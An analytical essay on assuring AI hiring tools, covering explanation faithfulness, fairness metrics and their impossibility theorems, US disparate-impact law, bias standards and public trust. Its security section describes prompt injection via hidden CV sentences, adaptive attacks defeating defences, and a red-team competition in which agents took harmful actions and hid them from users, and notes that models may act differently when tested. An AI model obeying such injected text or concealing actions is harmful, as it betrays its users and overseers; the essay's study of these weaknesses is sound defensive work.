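This argument is strongest when an explanation is meant to help someone perform a task. If pilots in a simulator catch more of a system's errors with its explanations than without them, the explanations are useful, even if they simplify how the network works. EASA's preference for short explanations in the cockpit makes sense for this reason.

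User tests and vendor documentation are weaker evidence of why a hiring tool rejected a particular applicant. A user test might show that applicants find "you lacked experience" clear without revealing that the tool rejected them for something else. The documentation might describe the model's features and average error rate without establishing why it rejected this person. The comparison with human recruiters also has a limit, because a firm can run one tool on thousands of applications, and the same misleading explanation could reach everyone it rejects.

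An assessor can often test faithfulness without access to a model's inner workings. For example, the assessor can easily check the claim "without the gap, you would have passed" by submitting the same application without the gap. This requires only the version of the tool that made the decision and permission to send it altered applications, so the vendor can keep its code and weights secret. Regulators could reasonably require any firm that gives applicants such reasons to allow this test.

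The method works best for specific claims. An assessor who never thinks of altering the postcode won't discover that it matters, and a vendor could program the tool to recognise altered applications. Access to the model and its training data would help with both problems. EASA suggests that aviation authorities decide early what documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and what they should leave to independent assessors.

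A firm can also choose a model simple enough to read. The six-cell table above fully describes the two-feature tool, so nobody needs separate software to guess why it gave a score of 30. Phillips and colleagues report that some researchers think accuracy and readability usually conflict, while others, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argue that a readable model can often do just as well. For a tool that sifts warehouse applications, a vendor could train both a readable model and an opaque one and compare their errors before claiming that it needs the opaque one.

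## Fairness: which measure, and what threshold

A faithful explanation might show a rejected applicant that the tool lowered her score because of a gap in her employment. To find out whether the tool treats women fairly in general, an assessor has to compare its decisions on many applicants. Assessors can make this comparison in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same tool.

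### Three measures of the same decisions

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. In group A, 50 of them could do it, and in group B, 20. The tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
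| Total selected | 45 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

Let S = 1 if the tool selects an applicant and 0 if it rejects them, and let Y = 1 if the applicant is qualified and 0 if not. An assessor could ask for any of these:

- *Equal selection rates*: P(S = 1 | A) = P(S = 1 | B). The tool fails, because it selects 45% of group A and 24% of group B, a ratio of 0.53.
- *Equal error rates*: P(S = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(S = 1 | Y = 0, B) and P(S = 0 | Y = 1, A) = P(S = 0 | Y = 1, B). The tool passes, because it wrongly selects 10% of the unqualified and wrongly rejects 20% of the qualified in both groups.
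- *Equal precision*: P(Y = 1 | S = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = 1, B). The tool fails, because 89% of the people it selects from group A are qualified, but only 67% of those from group B.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls these criteria statistical parity, error rate balance and predictive parity. There is a reasonable argument for each. A qualified applicant wants the same chance as any other qualified applicant, which depends on error rates. A recruiter wants a pass to mean the same thing for everybody, which is predictive parity. Otherwise the recruiter has reason to trust passes from group B less, which would hurt the qualified people in that group. Someone who looks at the interview list will notice the selection rates, which statistical parity compares.

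### Why the tool cannot pass on all three

The vendor could try to repair the tool, but each repair breaks something else:

| Version | Selected from A and B | Selection ratio | Qualified selected, A and B | Unqualified selected, A and B | Precision, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 and 24 | 0.53 | 80% and 80% | 10% and 10% | 89% and 67% |
| Equal precision | 45 and 18 | 0.40 | 80% and 80% | 10% and 2.5% | 89% and 89% |
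| Equal selection rates | 45 and 45 | 1.00 | 80% and 100% | 10% and 31% | 89% and 44% |
| No mistakes | 50 and 20 | 0.40 | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 100% and 100% |

To equalise precision, the tool has to turn away six of the eight unqualified people it selected from group B. An unqualified applicant from group A is then four times as likely to be selected as one from group B. To equalise selection rates at 45%, the tool has to select 45 people from group B, which has only 20 qualified members, so at least 25 of those selected are unqualified. A tool that made no mistakes would have a selection ratio of 0.40, which is worse than the original tool's ratio.

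The vendor could equalize both selection rates and precision by selecting 18 people from each group, 16 of them qualified. But a qualified person would then have a 32% chance of being selected in group A and an 80% chance in group B.

Chouldechova proved that the conflict between precision and error rates is general. Let p be the *base rate*, which is the share of a group that is qualified. Let FPR be the share of unqualified people the tool selects, FNR the share of qualified people it rejects, and PPV its precision. In a group of N people, the tool selects FPR × (1 − p)N unqualified people and (1 − FNR) × pN qualified ones. The first number divided by the second must equal (1 − PPV)/PPV, and rearranging gives:

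FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For group A this comes to 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10, and for group B to 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10. If precision and FNR were the same in both groups, only p/(1 − p) would differ, at 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. Their FPRs would then have to differ, unless the tool never selected an unqualified person.

The result came from a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made the program, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both were right. In those records, 51% of black defendants and 39% of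 white defendants reoffended within two years, so ratings with equal precision had to have unequal error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions. The scores should be *calibrated* in each group, so that among people with a score of 0.7, about 70% are qualified. The average score of qualified people should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of unqualified people. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

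This is because a group's average score must equal its base rate, p, if the scores are calibrated. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x that of unqualified people. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, or x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). If qualified people average 0.8, unqualified people must average 0.2 in group A and 0.05 in group B. The two groups can match on both averages only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

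Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions cannot hold together, even approximately, unless prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof applies to any way of scoring people, so replacing the tool with human recruiters would not avoid the problem.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems prove that no tool can meet all of these statistical requirements at once in ordinary conditions. They don't rule out a fair tool, since someone may have good grounds for demanding only one of the requirements. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend any. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept. She thinks equal selection rates suit employment or university admissions, where the law may require them, but finds them hard to justify for predicting crime.

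The conflict is also small when the base rates are close. If 45% of group B were qualified instead of 20%, the original tool would have a precision of 89% for group A and 87% for group B, and a selection ratio of 0.92. A vendor that blames mathematics for a large gap should therefore have to show the base rates and show that no better tool was available, since a bad tool can fail all three criteria for reasons unrelated to the theorems.

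A more serious problem is that somebody has to decide who counts as qualified. Suppose the label comes from supervisors' ratings of past workers, and 40 people in group B could do the job, but supervisors would recognise only 20 of them. The tool selects 16 of those 20, and two of the other 20, whom the records label unqualified. The audit still shows that the tool finds 80% of the qualified people in each group, when in group B it finds only 18 out of 40, or 45%. No calculation on the same records would reveal this. The crime data have the same weakness, because they usually record whether the police arrested someone again, which depends on where the police look.

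Employers also rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have done. They can check the tool's precision by tracking how the people they hire perform, but they can't calculate its error rates without information on those they turned away. Selection rates are much easier to calculate because they require only a record of who applied, who got through and which group they belonged to. This is probably one reason why hiring regulators start with selection rates.

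### The four-fifths guideline

American agencies have used a numerical threshold since 1978, when four of them adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, as published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, EEOC (2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of *adverse impact*. The tool in the example has a ratio of 0.53, far below the 0.8 threshold.

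Agencies can apply the guideline flexibly. They may disregard a large gap based on small numbers, since one more selection could close much of it. A gap smaller than one-fifth can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". With 50,000 applicants of each sex, the difference between selection rates of 40% and 39% would be hard to explain by chance, but an agency might not think it mattered in practice.

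The agencies also look first at the whole hiring process. If the tool rejects many women but the interviews favour them, so that the final hires show no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually take action over the tool. But the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that people rejected at one step can still sue over that step, even if the final results show no adverse impact.

An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact can defend it by *validating* it, meaning that it shows the procedure is related to the job. The Guidelines accept three kinds of study:

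| Type of study | What the employer of warehouse workers might show |
|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Applicants with higher scores later make fewer packing errors |
| Content | The test consists of tasks that workers really do, such as reading a delivery note |
| Construct | The test measures a characteristic, such as spatial reasoning, that matters for doing the job well |

Evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify ranking applicants by score. The employer should also look for an equally valid procedure with less adverse impact.

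Under the four-fifths guideline, a low ratio therefore means that an employer has to produce more evidence, but it does not establish that the tool is unfair. The tool in the example selects 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified ones, so its vendor could probably validate it if the label is sound. New York City's Local Law 144 adopted the ratio but not the threshold or the duty to validate. For Burrows, the first question about an AI screen, as about any older test, is whether it measures what the job requires. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how the existing rules on adverse impact may apply to such software.

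### The guideline's legal standing

The Justice Department rejected this approach on June 9, 2026, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment. Under *disparate-impact liability*, an employer can break the law by using a practice that disproportionately harms one group, even if the harm is unintended. The opinion concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and would presume that tests and other requirements are job-related.

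Its main argument is that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. For example, the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The department could keep the results and risk a lawsuit, or discard them and deny promotion to people who had earned it.

This objection has some force against the version of the tool with equal selection rates, which selects 25 unqualified people from group B to reach a target. American law already forbids employers from setting different pass marks by race or sex. But the Guidelines do not require equal rates. A firm could also narrow a gap by dropping a factor unrelated to ability, such as the applicant's postcode, while still giving everybody the same test. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral change discriminatory if its purpose is to alter the racial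 balance. On that view, a firm that dropped postcodes after a bias audit would be safer if it could show that postcodes did not predict performance.

The opinion does not change the statute, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still be liable, because it lacks the force of law. A court case still has three steps:

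1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The Guidelines may not last long. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its own hiring rules in July 2026. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that EEOC planned to withdraw its interpretive guidelines in November, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal then went to the White House for review. No final withdrawal had appeared by early December.

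Withdrawal would remove the official method for validating a test, but not the applicant's right to sue or the employer's need for a defence. EEOC's power to make binding rules under Title VII was always limited, and EEOC (2026) describes it as covering only procedure, records and reports. Courts have found the validation methods persuasive for decades, so they may keep using them. A firm with a ratio of 0.53 should therefore keep its validation study, even if the text that calls for one is withdrawn.

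### What the bias standards settle

Under the UK's fairness principle, AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes. The principle specifies no ratio, and the government expects technical standards to supply the detail.

The most widely used document is ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), known as TR 24027. It covers sources of unwanted bias, metrics for assessing bias and fairness, and strategies for treating bias, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service. The British Standards Institution's testing service uses it to make its measurements consistent. European standards bodies adopted it as CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2025), a draft from September 2025, would adopt it in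 India without changes.

Its companion, ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), covers techniques for reducing bias at every stage of a system's life. In general, a developer can change the training data, for instance by giving more weight to successful workers from group B. They can also penalise unequal results during training, or adjust the decisions afterwards. Adjusting them with a separate pass mark for each group is often technically the easiest method, but it would be illegal for an American employer.

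The UK government lists both documents under the question "Is some bias acceptable?", but neither sets an acceptable level. TR 24027 is a technical report, so it gives information and contains no requirements, and TS 12791 covers how to treat unwanted bias, not how much of it may remain. Two auditors can take the same definition of precision from TR 24027 and still disagree, as CDEI predicted, about whether 89% against 67% is good enough.

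CEN and CENELEC are also drafting a European standard on bias, prEN 18283, to support the AI Act. Its title covers requirements for managing bias as well as concepts and measures, so it could go further than TR 24027. If it requires vendors to say which measure they chose and why, a regulator could at least see when a vendor has picked the only test its tool passes.

### India's fairness rating

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), which writes technical standards for the government's telecoms department, published a voluntary standard in 2023 for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. The assessment has three stages:

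1. The assessor estimates the risk of bias, which depends on what the system does and whom it could harm.
2. The assessor chooses metrics and sets a threshold for each, in view of that risk.
3. The assessor tests the system on different groups and scenarios and compares the results with the thresholds.

Setting the thresholds before testing is sensible because a vendor then can't change them to suit the result. The standard still leaves much to the judgment of whoever sets them.

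*Fairness Score and process standardization* proposes using the results to calculate a Bias Index for each protected attribute, such as sex or age, and an overall Fairness Score for the system, with certificates from third-party auditors. Buyers can use the index to see which attribute has the worst bias and the score to compare products.

A simplified calculation shows how a rating of this type works, and what can go wrong with it. Suppose groups A and B are men and women. For each metric, the assessor divides the women's result by the men's and measures how far the ratio is from 1:

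| Metric | Women's result divided by men's | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Share of qualified people selected | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The average distance, 0.24, is the index for sex. If the index for age is 0.06, the average of the two is 0.15, and subtracting it from 1 gives a score of 0.85. That sounds quite good, but the tool selects women at about half the rate of men. If the assessor adds two attributes with an index of 0.02 each, the score rises to about 0.92, though nothing has changed for women.

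Because of the impossibility results, a score that rewards equality on every metric also penalises even a perfect tool when base rates differ. The tool that makes no mistakes has distances of 0.60, 0 and 0, which average 0.20, so it appears only slightly fairer than the original. A buyer would learn more from the separate metrics and base rates than from the combined score.

The TEC standard deals mainly with data in tables and with models that learn from labelled examples. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) proposes extending it to images, free text and generative AI, including language models.

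### Four British projects

The UK government's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which ended in March 2025, paid four teams to work on bias in particular systems. Coefficient Systems worked on software that screens CVs, and King's College London worked on a model that warns hospital staff about patients at risk of cardiac arrest. The Alan Turing Institute set out to build a toolkit for checking language models in finance, and the Open University worked on AI in higher education.

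The choice of fields was useful because errors have such different consequences in them. A hospital will accept many false alarms to avoid missing one cardiac arrest, so it should care most about whether the model misses more cardiac arrests in one ethnic group than in others. A recruiter with ten interview places can't accept false alarms so freely. Because of these differences, the projects could produce methods and worked cases for each field but could hardly have produced one threshold for all four. The projects also lasted only about eleven months, which leaves little time to find out whether a repaired system treats people more equally once an organisation relies on it.

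### Language models and bias benchmarks

A language model that reads CVs is harder to test, partly because its developer may never have tested it on hiring. Many developers report scores on general bias benchmarks, which typically give the model a short prompt and check whether its answer follows a stereotype, such as that nurses are women.

In *Bias in Language Models* (2025), Kristian Lum, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues tested whether such scores predict bias in more realistic tasks. They compared three standard measures of bias about gender and occupation with matching tests in which models wrote children's bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. The standard scores did not correlate significantly with the realistic ones. Choosing the least biased model by the standard tests would have identified the least biased model in realistic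 use no more often than guessing.

The study covered one kind of bias and a limited number of models, so it could have missed a weak correlation. Writing stories is also quite different from rejecting applicants. Still, the study's result puts the burden of proof on a vendor that offers a benchmark score as evidence of fair hiring.

Earlier work had suggested that simply telling a model not to discriminate could remove its bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks studied hiring and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, despite the instructions not to discriminate. The models favoured women over men and black candidates over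 white ones, so an auditor who checked only for discrimination against women would have missed this bias.

Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, and Karvonen and Marks simulated employers instead of observing real ones. Their result is still good evidence that the assessor should test the model with the firm's own instructions and realistic CVs. Submitting matched CVs under different names, as in CDEI's example of a bias audit, avoids the dispute about who is qualified. But this test misses rules that treat every name alike, such as a penalty for gaps in employment, so the assessor also needs the selection rates.

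## Security: what a passed test shows

For an AI system, *security* means resistance to deliberate manipulation, theft and misuse. Evidence of security therefore has to allow for attackers who look for weaknesses and try another method when one fails. An assessor who tests a hiring tool for bias, by contrast, can assume that ordinary applicants are not trying to defeat the test.

Official lists often put security in the same item as safety and robustness, but they are different properties. Suppose the screening tool uses a language model to read CVs. It lacks robustness if it misreads a badly scanned CV, and it lacks security if it passes an applicant because she hid a sentence in her CV telling it to. Neither failure puts anyone in physical danger, so the tool could still be safe in the aviation regulators' sense. A runway detector could be unsafe for either reason, if dirt on the lens or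 tampered training photographs cause it to fail. Good results with dirty lenses are weak evidence of security, because an attacker can choose the change that does the most damage.

### What the official documents require

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) addresses attacks that ordinary software doesn't face. These include *data poisoning*, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from, and prompt injection, such as the hidden sentence in the CV. In a consultation, 80% of respondents supported the plan to publish a code and turn it into a global standard.

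ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, made the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and a European standard that December. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles, from training staff to deleting old models. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a draft standard for this requirement, covers poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and *confidentiality attacks*, which extract secrets such as the training data from a model's answers. The draft leaves out conventional computer security, so a vendor that follows it still has to protect its passwords and servers. The draft does not guarantee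 protection against all attacks. A vendor that cannot reasonably use a technique may use another if it justifies the choice in its documentation.

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* has three objectives for information security. The developer should identify the security risks that affect safety, document how it will reduce them, and verify that its protections work. EASA points out that an attacker who probes a model to copy it may also learn how to mislead it.

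An assessor can check some of these provisions by reading documents and others by inspecting the system, but some require an attack:

| Way of checking | ETSI | CEN-CENELEC draft | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Threat analysis; sources of public training data; policy for receiving reports of weaknesses | Records of threats, vulnerabilities, risks and tests | Risk assessment; plan for reducing the risks |
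| Inspection | Access controls; permissions on other systems; separate environment for development | Measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks | Analysis and review of the protections |
| Attack | Security tests before release; attempts to reconstruct the model or its training data from its outputs | Tests with poisoned data and hostile inputs; red teaming | Robustness tests aimed at security |

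Documents are the easiest evidence to check but also the weakest. A threat analysis can show that the vendor thought about hidden instructions in CVs, but not that the tool ignores them.

Inspection can provide strong evidence. ETSI requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. If an inspector confirms that the screening tool cannot send email, no hidden instruction can make it email one applicant's records to another. But the tool has to be able to give scores, so a hidden instruction could still raise an applicant's score, and someone has to attack the tool to find out how easily.

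ETSI says developers "shall" ensure that every system they release has undergone security testing, but it says only that they "should" use independent testers. The standard doesn't set a number of attempts or an acceptable success rate. A vendor whose own staff spent an afternoon attacking the tool could therefore argue that it had met the requirement.

### A hundred failed attacks

Suppose testers submit 100 manipulated CVs and the tool resists them all. If each attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all 100 fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

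p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The testers can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of such attempts would succeed. The same reasoning produced the figure of three billion flight hours in the aviation calculation.

Attackers can often try again, so a 3% success rate gives somebody who makes 100 independent attempts a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Even at 0.1%, an attacker with 100 attempts would have almost a 10% chance.

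The acceptable rate therefore depends on how often an attacker can try. A firm can limit each person to one application, although a determined applicant might use false names. An AI agent that reads thousands of emails a day gives attackers many more chances.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the testers paste one manipulative sentence into 100 CVs, they have mostly tested one idea, and the 3% bound is far too low. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test, but advanced models may behave differently if they detect that they are being tested.

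### Why adaptive attackers break the calculation

Even with independent attempts, the 3% bound holds only for attackers who choose their attacks as the testers did. If there are 1,000 ways to manipulate a CV and ten of them work, testers who try 100 at random have about a 35% chance of missing all ten. They would then report a success rate below 3%, which is correct for random attempts because 1% of them work.

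A real attacker who finds one of the ten that work can use it every time instead of choosing at random, and can sell it to other applicants. The success rate could then rise from 1% to nearly 100%, even though the tool hasn't changed and the testers calculated the 1% correctly.

Attackers can also study a defence and design their attacks around it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers have done this and easily got past defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%. A test that uses a fixed list of attacks cannot reveal this weakness, so testers should at least know how the defence works and have time to revise their attacks after each failure.

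### 464 people against 13 models

Dziemian and colleagues gave testers this kind of freedom in a public competition. Most of the lead researchers work for Gray Swan AI, a security company, and their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by trying to mislead 13 models acting as agents.

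Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task, such as checking a user's email, and let the attacker control one piece of what the agent read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. For example, the agent might mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants would not choose targets by reputation.

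Participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed some of the time. The strongest and weakest models compare as follows:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success rate when the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks from the whole competition | 2.5% | 45% |

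Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on all three measures, so the competition is good evidence that it was the harder of the two to mislead. The competition is less useful for giving either model a single attack success rate. A vendor could truthfully advertise that only one attempt in 200 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, although attackers succeeded in more than a third of the scenarios.

The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could practise as much as they liked before submitting an attempt for judging, and they submitted only about 68,000. The overall success rate was 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted.

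The results also show that treating attempts as independent can be misleading. One participant supplied 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not entered, the organisers might have missed a weakness common to most of the models. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

The choice of attacks matters as much as their number. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A vendor could therefore test a stronger model with hundreds of attacks that had worked on weak ones and get an impressive result that showed little about how well the model resists skilled attackers.

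A more skilled or patient attacker could succeed more often than the participants did, so Dziemian and colleagues use too strong a term when they call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks of this kind. They call them that because participants saw the conversation in advance and knew which action to cause, while real attackers usually know less. They also say the rates do not measure security in real use, and developers have since released newer models.

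An earlier competition shows that a few more attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded. The organisers then selected some of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the types of forbidden behaviour after one attempt at each type, and most models did so on nearly all types after ten.

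One successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but a passed security test shows only that particular people, with a certain amount of skill, time and access, did not find one in a particular version. A buyer should ask for these details and ask whether the testers could adapt their attacks.

EASA accepts that no commonly recognised protection for machine learning has proved effective in all cases, so it wants systems to fail safely when a new kind of attack gets through. For the screening tool, a recruiter could check the qualifications of everyone it passes before inviting them to interview, and so reject an unqualified applicant who had used a hidden sentence to get past the tool.

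### How a security certificate ages

Certifiers of ordinary IT products have decades of experience with attackers. Under the Common Criteria, a laboratory evaluates a product against written security requirements, and a certification body certifies the version the laboratory examined. Evaluators study the design and documents and also attack the product. For a more demanding certificate, the product must resist attackers with more expertise, time and equipment, so a buyer can learn how strong an attacker the evaluators assumed. The draft European standard for AI also has a section on what testers should assume the attacker knows.

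This rigour is slow and expensive, as the UK government noted in its 2025 roadmap. If the screening tool's vendor released a new model every month and certification took six months to a year, the certified model would be six to twelve versions old by the time the certificate was issued.

The standards also change slowly. The EU's scheme, which builds on the Common Criteria, lets certifiers keep using editions of the standards from 2008 and 2009 until the end of 2027 (EUR-Lex, 2025). That may be acceptable for a chip whose design never changes, but those editions were written before the language models that prompt injection targets existed.

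When a vendor changes a certified product, it can report the changes and their likely effects to the certification body. A minor change may need only a short review, while a major one requires a new evaluation. Engineers can often show that a new menu does not affect a program's encryption. It is much harder to show that retraining a neural network does not affect its security, because retraining can alter every weight. Even a small retraining could therefore require new attack tests.

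ETSI recommends but does not require treating a major update as a new version with its own security tests, and the standard does not define "major". Changing the written instructions given to a language model could also make it easier to manipulate, even if the model itself stays the same. ETSI recommends that developers log such changes, which would at least let an assessor see whether the test results still apply.

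In January 2026, ETSI (2026) announced a specification for automated, continuous assessment, because one-off audits were "no longer sufficient" for systems that change often. Automation makes it easy to repeat every known attack after each update, which should catch an update that reopens an old weakness. It is less likely to find a new kind of attack, so vendors still need skilled people to attack their systems from time to time.

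A model can also become less secure without any update, because attackers keep learning. EASA expects the protection of AI systems to lose effectiveness faster than that of standard aviation technology. A certificate for an AI model should therefore expire after a fixed period, even if the vendor changes nothing. Assessors could certify the parts that change slowly, such as permissions and access controls, and retest the model after every update and at regular intervals.

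### From safety to security in Britain

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute was being renamed the AI Security Institute. "Security" in the new name means protecting people from the misuse of AI, whereas the ETSI baseline is mainly about protecting AI systems from manipulation and theft. A model could resist all theft and manipulation and still help a paying customer plan a fraud.

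Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of Parliament's science committee that the new name better reflected the Institute's focus on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. He also thought the name matched what the public expected of the Institute, and argued that Britain could not benefit from AI without reducing these risks. He created a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. He also mentioned risks from AI models themselves, so the Institute's work still covered more than human criminals.

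The Institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, the government said the name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and Kyle insisted that its work would not change. But when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the Institute in 2023, he said it would explore all the risks "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, as The Independent reported. Bias was therefore part of the Institute's public remit, even if staff may have spent little time on it.

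Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called this change "disappointing" because attention was moving from bias and transparency to crime and national security, according to UKTN (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", as quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

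The government can reasonably reply that a specialised institute will do better work. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes different skills from testing whether it treats job applicants fairly, and few other bodies can do the weapons testing. Kyle also wrote in his letter that his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance.

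But these are weak substitutes. The Challenge ended the month after the letter, and the assurance market lacks the Institute's independence from the companies it assesses. If the screening tool's vendor builds on a model the Institute has tested, an employer learns something about the model's most dangerous abilities but still needs separate evidence of how the tool treats applicants.

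## Trust: whether assurance leads people to trust the right systems

Even perfect evidence about the screening tool can't show that recruiters and applicants trust it, because trust is their attitude towards the tool rather than a property of it.

According to CDEI, assurance produces justified trust by solving an information problem and a communication problem. For this to work, people have to notice the evidence, understand roughly what it covers, and end up trusting good systems more than bad ones. A badge that made people trust every system more would not help them choose between them.

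The assessor must also turn bad systems away. Suppose 100 good screening tools and 100 bad ones apply for a label:

| Certifier | Good tools labelled | Bad tools labelled | Share of labelled tools that are good | Share of unlabelled tools that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| Lenient | 90 | 80 | 53% | 33% |

The two labels could look equally reassuring on a recruitment page, but only the strict certifier's is a good reason to trust a tool. The lenient certifier's label is hardly better than a coin toss. The example assumes that every vendor applies for a label. In a voluntary scheme, a tool may lack one only because its vendor never applied.

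### Who the public wants to do the checking

British polls suggest strong support for checks of some kind. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that 89% of 1,928 UK adults polled in late 2025 wanted companies to hold back AI products until they were proven safe, even if that meant delays. Almost three-quarters agreed that some uses should be restricted or banned on ethical or social grounds despite their economic benefits. Few people would object to proof of safety, so the 89% may overstate how willing people are to wait.

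In a survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The figure was 62% in the institutes' previous survey, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. These results are evidence of demand for public rules, but much weaker evidence of demand for assessors hired by companies.

People can only look for evidence about systems they know exist. NatCen, a social research organisation, reports that 93% of UK adults had heard of driverless cars and 90% had heard of facial recognition in policing, but far fewer knew about less visible uses of AI. A job applicant could easily be unaware of a screening tool unless the employer had to disclose it, as in New York.

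The UK government wrote in its 2025 roadmap that, for the public, the organisation providing assurance is as important as the process. The finding comes from Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), which the government commissioned. The researchers recruited 35 people with different backgrounds and attitudes to technology, each of whom attended two online focus groups a week apart. The finding is plausible, but the government states it too confidently, because focus groups with 35 people cannot establish what the public thinks.

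None of the participants had heard of AI assurance. When deciding what to trust, they relied on well-known brands, friends' experiences, professional-looking websites and symbols such as the padlock in a web browser. They liked certification because it gave them another quick way to judge a product, provided that the certifier was expert and independent. They did not trust developers to check their own products, because developers profit from selling them.

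Some of the details are awkward for British policy. Participants found "a certified product" the clearest of the types of certification described to them, but the roadmap leaves out product certification. The phrase "trusted third party", which is close to the roadmap's title, did little to reassure them. They couldn't tell whether it meant an independent body or a business, and in the British market it will often mean a business.

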